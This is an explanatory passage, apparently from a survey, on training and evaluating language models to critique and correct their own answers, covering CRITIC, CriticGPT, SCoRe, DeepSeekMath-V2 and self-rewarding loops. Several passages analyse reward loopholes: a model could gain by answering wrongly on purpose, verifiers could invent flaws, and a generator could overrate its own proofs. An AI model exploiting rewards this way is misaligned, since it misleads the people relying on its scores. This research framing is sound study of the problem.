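In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested how much an outside signal helps a model revise its answers. ChatGPT answered a factual question, wrote search queries to check the answer, read a short extract from the top result and then revised, for up to three rounds. The rule for stopping did not use an answer key. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. Over three sets of 500 questions, the average F1 rose from 62.1 to 69.8. When the model had to supply the evidence from memory instead of searching, the average reached only 64.4.

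Seeing the result of running its code helped a model revise only slightly or not at all. ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve the GSM8K problems, and 72.5% of them gave the right answer. Revision raised this to 78.2% when the model saw the result of running the program and to 77.0% when it didn't. On a similar set of problems, revision lowered the accuracy of an older model, text-davinci-003, from 84.0% to 80.7% with or without the results. Running a program exposes a crash or an absurd value, but the results probably helped so little because a program that solves the wrong problem can still run without error and return a plausible number.

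Kamoi and colleagues argue that letting a model search only when it revises makes the comparison with its first answer unfair, because the model could have searched before it answered. In CRITIC's experiments, searching first and answering once gave an average F1 of 61.6, no better than answering from memory. Checking those answers with further searches raised the average to 68.0. The check didn't help on HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from several articles. The answers there scored 50.2 before the check and 50.0 after it.

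## Can a model be trained to judge itself better?

Self-Refine, CRITIC and similar loops change only what the model reads. Developers can also change its weights by training it on examples of good and bad judgements. These examples can come from paid reviewers, an answer key, a stronger model or, in part, the model itself.

### Critiques learned from people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Hired labellers wrote questions about short texts and summaries that answered them. They also criticised the model's summaries and judged whether the model's own criticisms were valid. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. A single model learned all these tasks together, so it could use what it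 learned from writing summaries when criticising them.

Labellers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. When a summary contained a flaw that another labeller had planted to mislead readers, labellers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state all the flaws it can detect. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own probability that each summary contained a flaw. The other used a written critique of each summary, with a person judging whether the flaw was real and how serious it was. Choosing by probability gave better summaries than choosing by critique, which suggests that the model detected problems it didn't put into words. This gap was about as wide in large models as in small ones. On addition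 and reading-comprehension questions, however, choosing by critique gave better answers. The gap on summaries may also partly reflect cues other than flaws, since a model could learn that a certain writing style usually goes with poor summaries.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, started from the same weights as the versions of ChatGPT in the study. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, described each bug, and tried to make sure that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that had found it from one that merely sounded convincing. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and PPO trained CriticGPT to score well on them.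 Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. (The contractors had to rank their own bug descriptions too, and they typically rated them higher than independent raters did, so favouring one's own work is not peculiar to language models.)

On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues estimate, by what they call a naive extrapolation, that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

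CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, far more often than people did but less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus gave more complete critiques with more invented bugs. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the critiques stayed about as complete and had fewer invented bugs.

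### Why imitating corrections fails

An obvious way to teach self-correction is to collect wrong answers followed by right ones and train the model to imitate the change. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on problems from the MATH dataset in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answered a problem, received a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error, and answered again. An answer key determined which attempts were right.

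The researchers built two kinds of training set. One contained cases where the model had successfully corrected itself, and the other paired a wrong answer with a right answer from a separate attempt. They also tried adding cases where both answers were right. The last two columns give percentages of all problems.

| Training examples | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
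|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

A model trained only on successful corrections learned to change its answers whether or not they were wrong. When the training data also included right answers that were left unchanged, it mostly learned to leave all its answers alone. Either way, it did not learn to tell which answers needed changing.

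The examples also went out of date as training continued. The model got better at correcting first attempts written by the original model but worse at correcting its own new attempts, because its mistakes had changed. Actor-critic learning has a similar problem when the actor's behaviour changes while the critic is still predicting the results of the old policy.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes. But a model can earn a reward for correct answers either by learning to correct its errors or by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Both strategies do equally well on the training problems, and Kumar and colleagues found that models tend towards the second.

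Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training rewards correct second attempts and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. The model can't raise its reward by answering better the first time, so it has to get better at correcting. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. With α = 2, a second attempt earns 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −2 for spoiling a right one. (If the first attempt also received credit for this bonus, the model could gain by getting it wrong on purpose.)

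In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the correct remainder, 3.

Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy on MATH fell by 11.2 percentage points when it revised its answers. Training improved that change by 15.6 points, so the trained model must have gained about 4.4 points by revising. More than two thirds of the improvement came from eliminating the earlier loss. On the HumanEval programming problems, the change between attempts improved by 9.1 points. The model needs the answer key only during training, and afterwards has to decide for itself whether to change an answer.

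### Rewarding only the verdict

SCoRe never requires the model to say whether its first answer was right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model only to make that judgement. (This is a different group from the Chen, Qu and Wang who studied unreadable answers.) In each round, the model attempts every problem in a batch of mathematics problems eight times, and a program labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a key. The model is then shown a problem with one of its own answers and decides whether the answer is correct. It is trained with GRPO and rewarded for a verdict that matches the label, but not for solving the problem.

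Before this step, the program throws out malformed and overlong answers, along with any problem on which all eight attempts failed. It selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers from many problems. Without this balance, a model that got 90% of its answers wrong could earn 90% of the possible reward by judging every answer wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared 1,000 steps of this training with 1,000 steps of ordinary training on correct answers, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. To measure verification, they had the models judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The problem-solving figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

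| Weights | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after answer training | Correct verdicts after verdict training | Problems solved after answer training | Problems solved after verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

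The smallest model initially judged answers less accurately than the 50% expected from random guessing. Training it to answer problems hardly improved its judging, but training it to judge helped a lot, and it then solved slightly more problems than the version trained to answer them. For the largest model, training to answer improved judging almost as much as training to judge did, and the answer-trained version scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME problems, against 11.7% for the judging-trained version. The conclusion that better answering doesn't bring better judging therefore rests on the two smaller models.

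The models trained on verdicts also solved problems with much less text. The largest averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, about a quarter of the 4,458 its answer-trained counterpart used. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model checking its work only when it suspects an error. To test that, they gave models the start of a solution, with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer more often than the original or the answer-trained model.

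Practice at judging could plausibly help with answering, because a model often has to work through a problem to judge an answer to it. But the answer-training baseline may also have been weak. Qwen's developers reported scores of about 55%, 66% and 76% on MATH for the three models before any of this training. On a 500-problem subset, the models scored 54.6%, 65.6% and 74.7% after verdict training, and 53.7%, 59.6% and 70.9% after answer training. The test conditions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but verdict training may have preserved much of an ability that answer training damaged.

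The 1.5-billion-weight model could use its new skill to choose among answers. When Chen and colleagues combined its verdicts with a majority vote over 32 answers, its score on one set of olympiad problems rose from 25.8% to 27.2%. Doing the same with the answer-trained model lowered its score on two of four tests and left one unchanged.

Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the smallest and largest models, 22.7% and 40.3%. For the 3-billion-weight model it gave 29.4%, no better than verdict training alone. Alternating also takes extra computation, because the model has to generate and learn from verdicts as well as answers.

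### Correcting one step at a time

A verdict on a whole solution doesn't show which step was wrong. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to catch a wrong step before they build on it. The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one and needs no separate reward model.

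The model first learns to prefer a right next step over a wrong one, given a correct partial solution. The wrong step is then left in the solution, and the model learns to prefer a continuation that flags the error and replaces the step over one that continues without correcting it. In one version, SFS-DPO, the flag is a stock phrase. In another, GPT-4o explains what was wrong. The paper calls SFS-DPO teacher-free, but the right and wrong steps in both versions come from an earlier published dataset, so the model doesn't decide for itself which steps are wrong.

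The gains are small. Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the plain version raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 1.1 points, and the version with explanations raised it by 1.4. Training models to prefer correct steps, without any training in correction, had already raised accuracy by about 0.9 points.

The trained models still missed most of their errors. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way flagged 33% of its wrong steps, or 36% with explanations. Models trained with two rival methods flagged 50% and 55%, but they scored about 2 to 3 points lower on MATH, and lower than the untrained model. The paper suggests that these models had learned to make corrections out of habit, even where nothing was wrong.

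### A verifier for proofs

An answer key can't grade a mathematical proof, and a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a language model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of its proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

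The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score and s is the mathematicians' score. A verifier can therefore get the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if the flaws it describes are imaginary. CriticGPT's false alarms were a similar problem.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians also rate the verifier's critiques, then trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, on those ratings. It checks whether the flaws in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating lowers the reward for inventing flaws. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the meta-verifier that measured this rise was also used in the training.

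The generator, which writes the proofs, needed training of its own to judge them. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore gave it the reward

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's self-assessment. If m is 1, a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits that it is worthless and nothing if it claims full marks. A proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.62 with an honest score and 0.5 with an inflated one. Honesty always pays, but a better proof pays more, so the best strategy is to find and repair flaws before finishing.

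However, the reward is only as accurate as the verifier. If the verifier and the generator both miss a flaw in a proof, the generator gets full reward for the wrong proof and for rating it correct. This could easily happen, because each generator starts from the verifier's weights.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert labels became more expensive. Yang and colleagues give this cost as one of the main reasons for interest in self-improvement. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checking. The verifier writes many independent critiques of each new proof, and several meta-verifications vote on whether to uphold each critique that reports a flaw. If the votes uphold enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they uphold none of the critiques that report a flaw, it gets a 1. The program discards unclear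 cases or sends them to experts.

Suppose the verifier detects a certain flaw only 20% of the time. The probability that at least one of sixteen independent critiques detects it is about 97%, and the proof then becomes a training example that trains the verifier to detect such flaws on the first try. But if the verifier never detects the flaw, more critiques don't help, and the proof gets a false label of 1. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and these labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training.

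In one of two tests of the finished model, the generator worked on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), revising each proof until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. The average score rose with the number of attempts allowed, and the proofs the generator rated highest were much better than average. But the verifier graded this test, and the generator had been trained to match the verifier's assessments.

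People graded the proofs for the competition problems, so those results are stronger evidence. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs using their critiques. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 critiques. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from China's 2024 national olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all 64 critiques. For the unsolved problems, the model had usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

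These contests contain only 24 problems, and the hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for the model. Even so, the model judged its own answers much better than GPT-4 did on puzzles, and its answers were far harder to check. This result required expert labels and thousands of critiques per problem.

### Other tasks and harder answers

This training would be more valuable if a model could learn to judge where labels are plentiful and use the skill where they are scarce. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated such flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison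 slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, while the 6% is not limited to those answers. Still, the test shows that a critic trained mainly on code could find faults in other kinds of answer, though it reported about three false or minor problems for every serious one.

Training in step-by-step correction also helped on unfamiliar problems. The SFS-DPO models had practised on school and competition mathematics. On 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems, which also have definite answers, the plain version raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points across the seven models, compared with 1.3 for learning to prefer right steps. Correction training added more here than on familiar problems, although 3.8 points on a test of this size is only about ten problems.

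For its 2025 language model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI extended self-judgement to requests that have no answer key, such as creative writing. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the model writes several responses to a request and compares them in pairs, using written criteria such as clarity, relevance and objectivity. The resulting ranking serves as the reward. The model first learned to judge from existing collections of preferences. During reinforcement learning, its developers kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check, hoping this would also improve its judgement of requests without an answer key.

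Practice on mathematics might help a model judge some qualities of writing, such as whether an essay contradicts itself, but it can hardly teach the model which of two endings is more moving. The criteria a model judges by also introduce biases. Kimi K2's criteria discourage responses that comment on or qualify themselves, and its developers acknowledge that this may favour confident answers even when the truth is uncertain.

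A judge must also assess answers that are harder to evaluate than those it learned from. Saunders and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in summarisation. People found fewer flaws in larger models' summaries, and those flaws were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. They caution that the trend was less clear on other tasks and might not hold if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic.

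Training on an answer key leaves a gap on the hardest problems. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all eight of the model's attempts failed, because such problems gave the judge little to learn from. The judge was therefore not trained on the problems furthest beyond the model's ability, where nearly every answer is wrong and a false acceptance is most likely to mislead. The repeated checking in DeepSeekMath-V2 provides labels for harder proofs, but only for flaws that the verifier can already find at least some of the time.

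## When can a model improve by training on its own verdicts?

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned from mathematicians before its own labels took over. A more basic loop uses the model's judgement as it is:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a set.
2. The same model judges every answer.
3. Training raises the probability of the answers it judged best.
4. The updated model goes back to the first step.

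A model that trains on its own verdicts gets no outside information about whether an answer is right, so it can improve only if it judges answers better than it produces them.

### Early versions and their human input

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an influential version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model answered requests designed to provoke harmful content, criticised each answer according to a written principle, and revised it. The researchers then trained the model to imitate its revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Nobody had to label answers as harmful or harmless. But people wrote the principles, and human ratings of helpfulness were used both to train the starting model and to supply the helpfulness part of the reward.

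Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, came closer to the basic loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 conversations written by people. To teach it to judge, they had the model evaluate answers that people had already ranked, then trained it on the 1,630 evaluations that agreed with the human ranking.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to every prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The scale was also human input, since the researchers wrote the criteria for each point, such as relevance or clarity. Training used DPO to make the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. Two rounds used about 4,000 and 7,000 such pairs.

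With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat its previous version in 55.5% of comparisons after the first round and lost in 11.7%. After the second round, it won 47.7% and lost 12.5%. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. Another outside model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each training run.

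Yuan and colleagues reported that the judge improved along with the writer, as they had hoped. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a version of the method for four rounds and found no steady gain in the judge's agreement with human preferences, which was 63.0% after the first round, then 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%.

### The size of the possible gain

Win rates mix the quality of the judge with the effects of training. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, separated them by measuring how much a model's verdicts could improve its answers before any training takes place. For a generator f and a judge g, they define the generation-verification gap as

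gap(f,g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average true quality of a set of answers. û_g is the judge's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. f[w(û_g)] is the generator's answers after weighting, which multiplies the probability of each answer by its weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. If f and g are the same model, the gap is the most a round of training can be expected to gain by copying the weighted answers.

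Take the earlier judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, when 40% of answers are right. Accepted answers are 64% right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. More generally, if a share p of the answers is right and the judge accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b,

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (a = b), however many it rejects. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap is negative and training on its verdicts should make the model worse.

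A strong model can't have a large gap, because few of its answers are wrong. If 95% of its answers are right, filtering with the same judge raises the share to 98.1%, a gap of only 3.1 points. Song and colleagues therefore also use the relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the distance from a perfect score and then averages over questions. On a single question, the weaker generator has a relative gap of 24/60, or 0.4, and the stronger one has 3.1/5, or about 0.6. In practice, a strong model's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle, so the judge would probably accept more of them.

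### Three conditions for improvement

A model can improve by training on its own verdicts only if its answers to the same question vary. If it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, even a perfect judge can't help, because no question has both a right answer to keep and a wrong one to discard.

The judge's weights also have to carry information about quality. Song and colleagues show that the gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with true quality on every question.

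Finally, training has to reproduce the weighted answers faithfully. If the trained model's quality is within ε of theirs, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε. For example, with a gap of 24 points and an ε of 5, it gains at least 19 points.

A model can also improve by more than the gap. This happened with two models after one round of training in Song and colleagues' experiments, because the models had learned to state their final answers in the format the grading program required.

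### Which models have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They used base models, which have had only their initial training on text, so that later training wouldn't affect the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. Depending on the method, the verdict was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a verdict or score that followed a written justification, or the result of a knockout tournament in which the model compared answers.

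On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the relative gap grew with the computation used in a model's initial training, at least when the model wrote a justification and a score. The relative gap was 1.6%, 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% for Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights. The absolute gap showed no such trend (0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points), because the larger models made fewer mistakes. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap may rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The evidence is thin because some families had only three or four models, and the pattern disappeared in two of the three families of chat-tuned models they tested.

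They also report that small models can't improve themselves, since the gap was zero or negative under nearly all methods. Their detailed results support this more for some models than others. The smallest Qwen1.5 model had a negative gap in six of eight settings, but the smallest Qwen2 model had a positive gap in seven of eight. Llama 2 7B had no negative gaps, although most of its gaps were tiny.

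The form of the verdict could matter as much as the size of the model. Qwen1.5 14B had a gap of −5.6 points when the program kept the answers with the highest probability of "Correct", and +1.8 points when the model wrote a justification and a verdict. Combining methods often helped because different methods made different mistakes. For Qwen2 7B, keeping only answers that passed three different checks gave a gap of 5.5 points, versus 4.7 for the best single check.

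The gap was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger generator. When the smallest Qwen2 model judged its own answers by the probability of "Correct", the gap was 3.4 points. When the largest model, with 72 billion weights, judged those answers, the gap was 24.9 points. A weak judge can do harm even where a strong model's own verdicts would help. When the smallest model judged the largest model's answers, the gap was −4.1 points, compared with 2.4 points when the largest model judged its own.

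### Where checking gave no advantage

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, every gap was below one point, and some were negative. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, but filtering by its own verdicts added at most 0.3 points. Davidson and colleagues found an advantage for checking facts, but they chose the false answers, whereas the models in *Mind the Gap* judged their own wrong answers. Its models are also older, and on this test they gave only the probability of "Correct".

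Most models had almost no gap on four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though the answers are easy to check in principle, since each row, column and quarter must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen2 72B was an exception. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the answers it accepted were right. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku.

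### Why the gains stop

Song and colleagues repeated the loop with four Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K, using written verdicts. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 to 72 billion weights. This took about four rounds on the harder MATH problems. When the 7-billion-weight model judged answers by the probability it gave the word "Correct", the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

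The earlier example suggests why. If the judge's errors were fresh accidents in every round, filtering would keep working. The share of right answers would rise from 40% to 64%, then to 83% and 93%. But suppose that the judge always makes the same mistakes. After one round, the model has learned to produce only the kinds of answer that the judge accepts, of which 64% are right. The judge now accepts everything, so there is nothing left to filter out and the model stays at 64%. Real judges are somewhere in between, and an early stop suggests that many of their errors are systematic. (Repeated rounds also made the models' answers less varied.)

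### Sharpening what the model already prefers

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't gain information about the world by processing its own outputs. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that self-training can still raise accuracy because a model may contain useful knowledge that it rarely expresses, and training on its own verdicts makes this knowledge easier to reach. They use the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts probability towards answers that the model itself scores highly.

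In the simplest case, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Training on this score can change the model's answers even though it already favours the most likely ones, because it writes one token at a time and the most likely opening may not belong to the most likely answer.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it has three equally likely ways to finish, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After B, it finishes in the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next fragment starts with A and misses the most likely answer. Computing the probability of a finished answer is easy, but Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that probably no fast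 general method exists.

They study two ways to train on such scores. One samples many answers to each question and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. The other uses the score r as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y|x) exp(r/β)

where π(y|x) is the original probability of answer y to question x. If r is the logarithm of that probability, the expression equals π(y|x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results. A model that gave three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would then give them with about 66%, 24% and 11%.

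Accuracy rises from 50% to 66% if the first answer is right, and falls from 30% to 24% if the second is. Sharpening helps only where the model's preferences are right more often than not, and the procedure doesn't test whether they are.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a repeated version, in which the score in each round is the log-probability under the latest model. If every update were exact and β stayed at 1, three rounds would raise the original probabilities to the eighth power. The most likely answer would go from 50% to 98%, whether or not it was right.

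In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model's preferences were often good enough to improve on the usual method of picking the most likely fragment of text at each step. The researchers tested seven models on six tasks, drew 50 answers per question and kept the one with the highest probability. For one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to MATH problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Training some of the models to imitate the selected answers also improved their accuracy, so they got part of the benefit without drawing 50 samples each time.

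Imitating the best samples works only if the original model gives good answers enough probability to appear among the samples, a condition Huang and colleagues call coverage. If a model produces a certain proof once in a million attempts, a batch of 50 will almost never contain it. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can in theory avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

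### Does sharpening create new abilities?

The information limit does apply to facts. A model that has never seen the date of a battle can't learn it by grading its own guesses, and the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions are consistent with this.

The limit is much less informative about reasoning. The number 8051 contains all the information needed to find its two factors, so a solver lacks only the computation. A model that learns to solve reliably in one attempt problems that used to take it fifty has become more useful, even without any outside information. In principle it could also improve further by mastering easy problems and then using the same steps in harder ones. Song and colleagues considered this possibility, but the only gains they saw beyond the gap came from better formatting.

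### A strict test with logic puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how close a closed loop can come to training with true labels. The team, based mostly at Google, gave each model a set of questions without answers. The model had to produce every solution, verdict and piece of feedback itself. (The models had already been through ordinary instruction training, which includes human input.)

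Most of their experiments use Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight. But then his statement would be true and Ann would also be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. A puzzle has 4 possible answers with two people and 256 with eight, so researchers can set the difficulty precisely.

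The model wrote eight solutions to each training puzzle and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, the program labelled a solution right if at least 60% of its verdicts were "right", labelled it wrong if at least 60% were "wrong", and discarded the rest. DPO then trained the model to prefer the solutions labelled right. In a second version, the model criticised and revised a solution for up to four rounds. When it judged a solution wrong and the next revision right, the two became a training pair.

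The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. To solve a puzzle, a model had to identify every person correctly. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved after one round of training. For the Gemma models, the column for plain verdicts shows the best of four thresholds, which slightly favours self-training.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True labels |
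|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

The 1-billion-weight model gained almost nothing at one threshold, and at the other three its score fell to between 5.6% and 6.5%. When Qi and colleagues gave it 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to judge, it accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. Revision didn't help, because the model spoiled nearly as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones.

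The 4-billion-weight model was also a surprisingly poor judge, accepting 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones. Before training, it solved 62% of the puzzles involving two or three people. Filtering its solutions at those acceptance rates would raise the share of right ones to only about 67%, but after training it solved 70.9%. The sample of 100 solutions may have understated its judging ability, or the rejected solutions may have added to the benefit of DPO training. After one round, its judging had improved along with its answering, and it accepted 31 of 50 right solutions and only 9 of 50 wrong ones.

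For the 12-billion-weight model, revision added 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 for true labels. This is the study's best evidence that a closed loop can nearly replace true labels. But the model already solved 78% of the two- and three-person puzzles, so even true labels may have had little room to improve it. Qi and colleagues don't report the same comparison for this model trained on harder puzzles.

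### More rounds and harder puzzles

For the 4-billion-weight model, second and third rounds on the same puzzles raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%. Using puzzles with four or five people in the second round instead raised it slightly more, to 44.8%. Training on true labels in both of these stages raised it to 53.3%. Qi and colleagues use this last figure when they describe a persistent gap of roughly 8 to 13 points, but some of the self-trained versions never saw the harder puzzles. When both kinds of training used the same puzzles, the gap was 5.9 points after one round on easy puzzles and 8.5 points after both stages.

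True labels made most of their difference on the harder training puzzles. A model that used its own verdicts for the easy stage and true labels for the hard stage also reached 53.3%, so replacing the true labels in the easy stage did not lower the result. When true labels came first and the model's own verdicts second, the best result was 48.0%. A developer with a limited budget for labels might therefore spend it on the hardest questions, although the evidence for this is narrow because it comes from one model on one kind of puzzle.

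The same pattern appeared on the hardest test puzzles, which had six to eight people. The 4-billion-weight model solved 10.3% of them at first, 17.5% after one round of training on its own verdicts and 20.6% after the two-stage version, so some of what it learned on small puzzles carried over to larger ones. With true labels in both stages, it solved 28.2%. The 12-billion-weight model went from 24.4% to 27.5% with revision, about the same as the 27.0% it reached with true labels. The 1-billion-weight model solved at most 1% before or after any training.

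### Ordinary mathematics questions

The gains were much smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained two models on their own verdicts for 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions that can't be checked automatically. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B before | Gemma 3 4B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
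|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 75.8 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 53.7 | 55.1 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| Problems with tables (TabMWP) | 84.5 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0 | 33.2 | 18.1 | 17.6 |

Doubling the training set to 40,000 pairs brought little further improvement, and it made Gemma slightly worse on the table problems and the logic puzzles.

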